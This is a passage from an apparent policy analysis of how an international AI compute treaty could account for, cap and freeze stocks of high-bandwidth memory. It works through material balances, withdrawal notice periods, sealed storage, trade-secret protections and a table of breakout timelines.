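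The length of the notice period has precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal and the Outer Space Treaty a year, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months. The duty to give up equipment goes further than anything Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties. A state leaving to build powerful AI would have little reason to comply, except that the draft would permit sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

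Finke recommends a much shorter notice period because he worries about a different danger. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The members need to be free of the limit soon enough to stay ahead. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build. Four months is shorter than the notice period in roughly 70% of the 86 agreements he compared it with.

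In this argument, construction time limits how long the notice period can be, since members bound for longer could fall behind the outsider. Stockpiling also requires a minimum notice period, because the remaining parties need time to respond to the state that leaves. It may be impossible to meet both conditions. Finke notes that his scenario assumes members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power. If they could, they could accept a longer notice period.

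Certification would also depend on records that inspectors had kept before anyone gave notice. To certify that a state could not finish a cluster, inspectors would need to know how many memory stacks it had. They probably couldn't reconstruct a decade of purchases in a year, since outsiders still don't know how many stacks China bought in 2024.

### A material balance for HBM

A material balance, the method nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium, could provide those records. Inspectors start with the amount in store at the last count, add what came in and subtract what went out. This gives the amount that should be there, which they compare with what they find.

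The stack is the natural unit for counting HBM, because makers test each one before selling it. The inspectors would cover memory plants, packaging plants and warehouses to check that each stack leaving one site arrived at another. The table shows an invented country that makes and imports 10 million stacks a year.

| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| In store at the last count | 800,000 |
| Add stacks made in the country | 7,000,000 |
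| Add imports | 3,000,000 |
| Subtract stacks in 900,000 finished accelerators | 7,200,000 |
| Subtract stacks lost in 225,000 failed packages | 1,800,000 |
| Subtract exports | 300,000 |
| Subtract damaged stacks that inspectors saw destroyed | 100,000 |
| **Should be in store now** | **1,400,000** |
| Inspectors' count | 1,200,000 |
| **Missing** | **200,000** |

Each line needs its own evidence. Import figures should match the foreign seller's delivery records. Inspectors can check the number of finished accelerators against records from the tracking system that drafts already propose, then multiply by the eight memory stacks in each. They would also have to open a sample of the warehouse boxes, since an intact label doesn't prove that a box contains working memory.

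The missing 200,000 stacks are 2% of the year's supply. They would fill 25,000 packages and, at an 80% yield, produce 20,000 accelerators, equivalent to about 15,600 H100s. A hundred CloudMatrix systems contain 38,400 accelerators, so the missing stacks would supply just over half that number. Scher and colleagues' calculation for 16 H100s implies that a cluster equivalent to 15,600 H100s could reach their training limit in about 18 hours.

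The size of the industry determines whether a 2% error is acceptable. The next table applies that error rate to three yearly totals: the 1.5 million stacks that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for China in 2026, the invented country's supply, and a rough estimate of world output.

| Stacks a year | Hidden by a 2% error | Accelerators from hidden stacks | Error that would hide memory for 100 CloudMatrix systems |
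|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 30,000 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 3.8% |
| 90 million | 1.8 million | 180,000 | 0.4% |

A balance that works well for a young memory industry could become too imprecise as the industry grows. China's output is rising quickly, so inspectors would have to measure it more accurately every year to keep the possible hidden stock from growing.

### Where errors would come from

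Finished memory stacks should be easier to account for than uranium, which can be a gas or powder that sticks to pipes. Inspectors can count stacks and, if makers give each one a serial number, track them individually. The US export rule of December 2024 already relies on such counts, with a tolerance of 1%.

Misreported yields are a more serious problem. Suppose a memory plant reports that 60% of its stacks work when the true figure is 62%. If it declares 10 million good stacks, it has about 330,000 more undeclared. Yields vary widely between companies and improve with practice, so an inspector could not dismiss a low figure as implausible. Plants would have to keep their failed stacks until inspectors had counted them and tested a sample.

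The packaging plant needs even closer attention. If the plant in the example reported an 80% yield but achieved 82%, it could hide 22,500 finished accelerators, more than anyone could make from the 200,000 missing stacks. Comparing the counts of different parts would not reveal this, because each package falsely reported as failed would account for its dies and substrate as well as its memory. Inspectors would have to see the failed packages.

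Repeated counts help to separate mistakes from theft, because random errors partly cancel out over time. If random errors make the balance uncertain by 200,000 stacks a year, the uncertainty over four years is about 400,000, while a state that removed 200,000 every year would be missing 800,000. A false yield figure would not cancel out, because it would hide stacks in every count.

The counts also need to be frequent. Packaging takes a month or two, so a state that took memory just after a yearly count could have accelerators long before the next one. Scher and colleagues propose updates every 90 days for chip clusters. That would be a reasonable minimum frequency for HBM counts, and large packaging plants could report monthly.

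If a balance showed a gap, the other parties would need a quick explanation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. The Council can then order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. It can order up to 20 inspections a year in any one country. But ordering an inspection also requires consensus, so the United States or China could veto a search of its own warehouses. An automatic right to inspect whenever the gap exceeded an agreed size would remove that veto.

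Searching for the missing stacks without such access would be nearly hopeless. Koopmanschap and Barten found that even a working cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Stored memory would be harder still to find, because it uses no power and produces no heat. Inspectors would have to rely on the accounts and on people with inside knowledge. Scher and colleagues propose whistleblower protections that would help, since they cover suppliers as well as employees.

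### Declaring existing stocks

Each party would have to declare its HBM, loose logic dies and other covered parts when it joined, because the first balance needs a starting figure. A false initial declaration could be very hard to detect, because if a state left a million HBM stacks out of it, every later balance could still match the declared stock.

Sellers' delivery records could help check declared stocks, especially recent purchases, although they may not show where intermediaries sent the parts. The parties could also encourage honest declarations by promising not to punish anyone for stocks declared at the start and by allowing owners to use them in permitted accelerators. Hidden memory would become less useful as accelerator designs changed, so the danger from a false first declaration should fall over time, provided the state no longer made accelerators that fit the old memory stacks.

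### Caps in months of use

A fixed cap like the one on Iran's uranium would not suit HBM. A cap of 384,000 stacks, the number needed for a hundred CloudMatrix systems, would cover only about three days of Nvidia's production in 2026.

A cap on stored parts measured in months of normal use would adjust to the size of the industry. Companies would rightly object that they need buffers against fires, earthquakes and late deliveries. Nvidia seems to have managed with about three weeks' supply in early 2026, so most manufacturers could probably tolerate a limit of one or two months, although no draft includes a test of this against company data.

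The limit should apply to a whole country, since a government could combine small stockpiles held by many companies. It should also be based on average past consumption that inspectors have checked. Otherwise a party could make extra accelerators for a few months to justify a larger stockpile.

A cap measured in months of normal use can still understate the danger of an importer's stockpile. As long as HBM is the input that limits production, a stockpile saves a country roughly the time its own plants would need to make the same number of stacks. Suppose a country uses 200,000 stacks a month but makes only 50,000. A three-month stockpile would hold 600,000 stacks, or a year of domestic output. If foreign suppliers stopped selling when the country withdrew, the stockpile could save it up to 12 months. For such a country, negotiators should measure the cap in months of the supply it would keep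 after leaving.

In a country with a very large chip industry, even a stockpile equal to one month's use of parts could supply several clusters, though the country's installed accelerators would usually be the greater danger.

### Sealed storage

Companies could keep memory above the cap in sealed storage and take it out to fill documented orders for permitted accelerators. This would resemble the arrangement for Iran's surplus centrifuges. Sealed storage would answer much of the objection about buffers, because a company would still own its reserve and could use it in an emergency.

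Seals and surveillance cameras are already routine in nuclear inspections. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites and over 1,400 cameras. Memory would need dry storage, and owners would want to replace old stacks with newer ones. Both needs are manageable if inspectors are present when the seals come off.

A seal lets the other parties see exactly how much memory a state took and when, but it can't stop the state from breaking it and using the stacks the same day. Storing the reserve in another country would delay the state. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option for AI infrastructure, which a host country could confiscate if its owner left the agreement. Memory is small and light enough to make this practical. But an importer that distrusted the host would see this as giving another government control over its supply, and might refuse to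 join on those terms.

### Freezing purchases after notice

A departing state could stockpile parts during its notice period, much as Chinese companies did before the December 2024 controls. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state remains a party during its 12 months of notice, so its AI chip purchases would apparently keep their presumption of approval, and its memory purchases would remain unrestricted.

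The country in the material balance imports 250,000 stacks a month. If sales continued during a four-month notice period, it would receive another million, enough for all 100,000 accelerators in the earlier breakout example. With 12 months' notice, it would receive 3 million. Lengthening the notice period without stopping sales could therefore make a breakout larger.

A purchase freeze would begin on the day a state gave notice that it was leaving. The other parties would stop delivering HBM, loose AI dies, matching substrates and the switch chips used in AI clusters. Ordinary optical transceivers are harder to include because telephone networks and other data centers also need them. Inspectors would count all covered stocks that same week, before the state could move them.

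The treaty would have to specify what happens to memory makers' long-term contracts, so that sellers do not have to choose between breaking a contract and violating the freeze. A clause suspending both delivery and payment would solve the legal problem, but sellers would still lose business.

A freeze on imports would do little to limit stockpiling by a country that made its own memory. The same invented country makes about 580,000 stacks a month, so it could accumulate 2.3 million in four months if it stopped using them. During the notice period, its new stacks would therefore have to go straight into permitted, tracked accelerators or into sealed storage.

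A careful government would know that giving notice of withdrawal would trigger a freeze, so it would buy everything beforehand. A cap already in force would limit how much it could stockpile. The freeze and the cap would therefore each be much weaker without the other.

### Trade secrets

A material balance would require some of a memory maker's most sensitive information, including its yields, output and customers. Competitors could use yields to estimate the maker's costs, and buyers could use them when negotiating prices.

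The draft by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to protect commercial secrets, following similar rules at the IAEA, whose staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. But it would require the technical body to pass everything it learned to the United States and China. South Korea would have good reason to object if both governments received the yields of Samsung and SK hynix, which compete with the American company Micron and China's CXMT.

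Inspectors could examine the records at the plant and report only the final balance and the size of any gap. The draft already has a similar rule for training runs, where inspectors may review code and data on site but not take them away. A company could also deposit encrypted records and unlock only the batches that an inspector picked at random.

These precautions would make audits less thorough, because governments would have to trust inspectors' conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten found chip tracking feasible without accounting for legal and commercial obstacles, which they warn may limit verification before technical ones do. The problem would be smaller for finished stacks than for yields, because inspectors can count stacks without knowing how they were made.

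### When a stockpile matters most

A store of parts is most dangerous when it makes breakout time shorter than the notice period. The next table uses the earlier example of a breakout with 100,000 accelerators. It assumes that the state starts making them on the day it gives notice and that a data center is ready, and it leaves out the weeks needed for installation.

| Parts in store | Accelerators ready | With 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
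|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | 8 months after the limits end | When the limits end |
| Enough HBM | Month 9 | 5 months after the limits end | 3 months before they end |
| Enough HBM and dies | About month 4 | About when the limits end | About 8 months before they end |

If breakout takes longer than the notice period, even a state that intends to cheat can't finish its new cluster while the agreement still binds it. A stockpile that makes breakout shorter than the notice period lets the state finish the cluster while it is still a party. To carry out a prohibited training run in the remaining months, a government that is already leaving would only have to break its promise. At the efficiency assumed by Scher and colleagues, 100,000 such accelerators could complete a run a hundred times their limit in about 15 days.

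A 12-month notice period gives the other parties more time if the state keeps to it, but it also makes stored memory more important. In the example, stored HBM alone is enough to finish the accelerators three months early. Under Finke's four-month notice period, the state would need both stored memory and stored dies to finish in time. With both, it could finish the smaller set of 38,400 accelerators in a little over two months.

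Inspectors may not be able to secure every store on the day of notice. If the state in the example had full stocks of both parts, securing the dies would delay it from about month 4 to month 9, and securing the memory would delay it to month 12. Inspectors should therefore secure the memory first. The order would be reversed for a state like South Korea, which could quickly replace the memory stacks from its own plants but might wait months for new dies.
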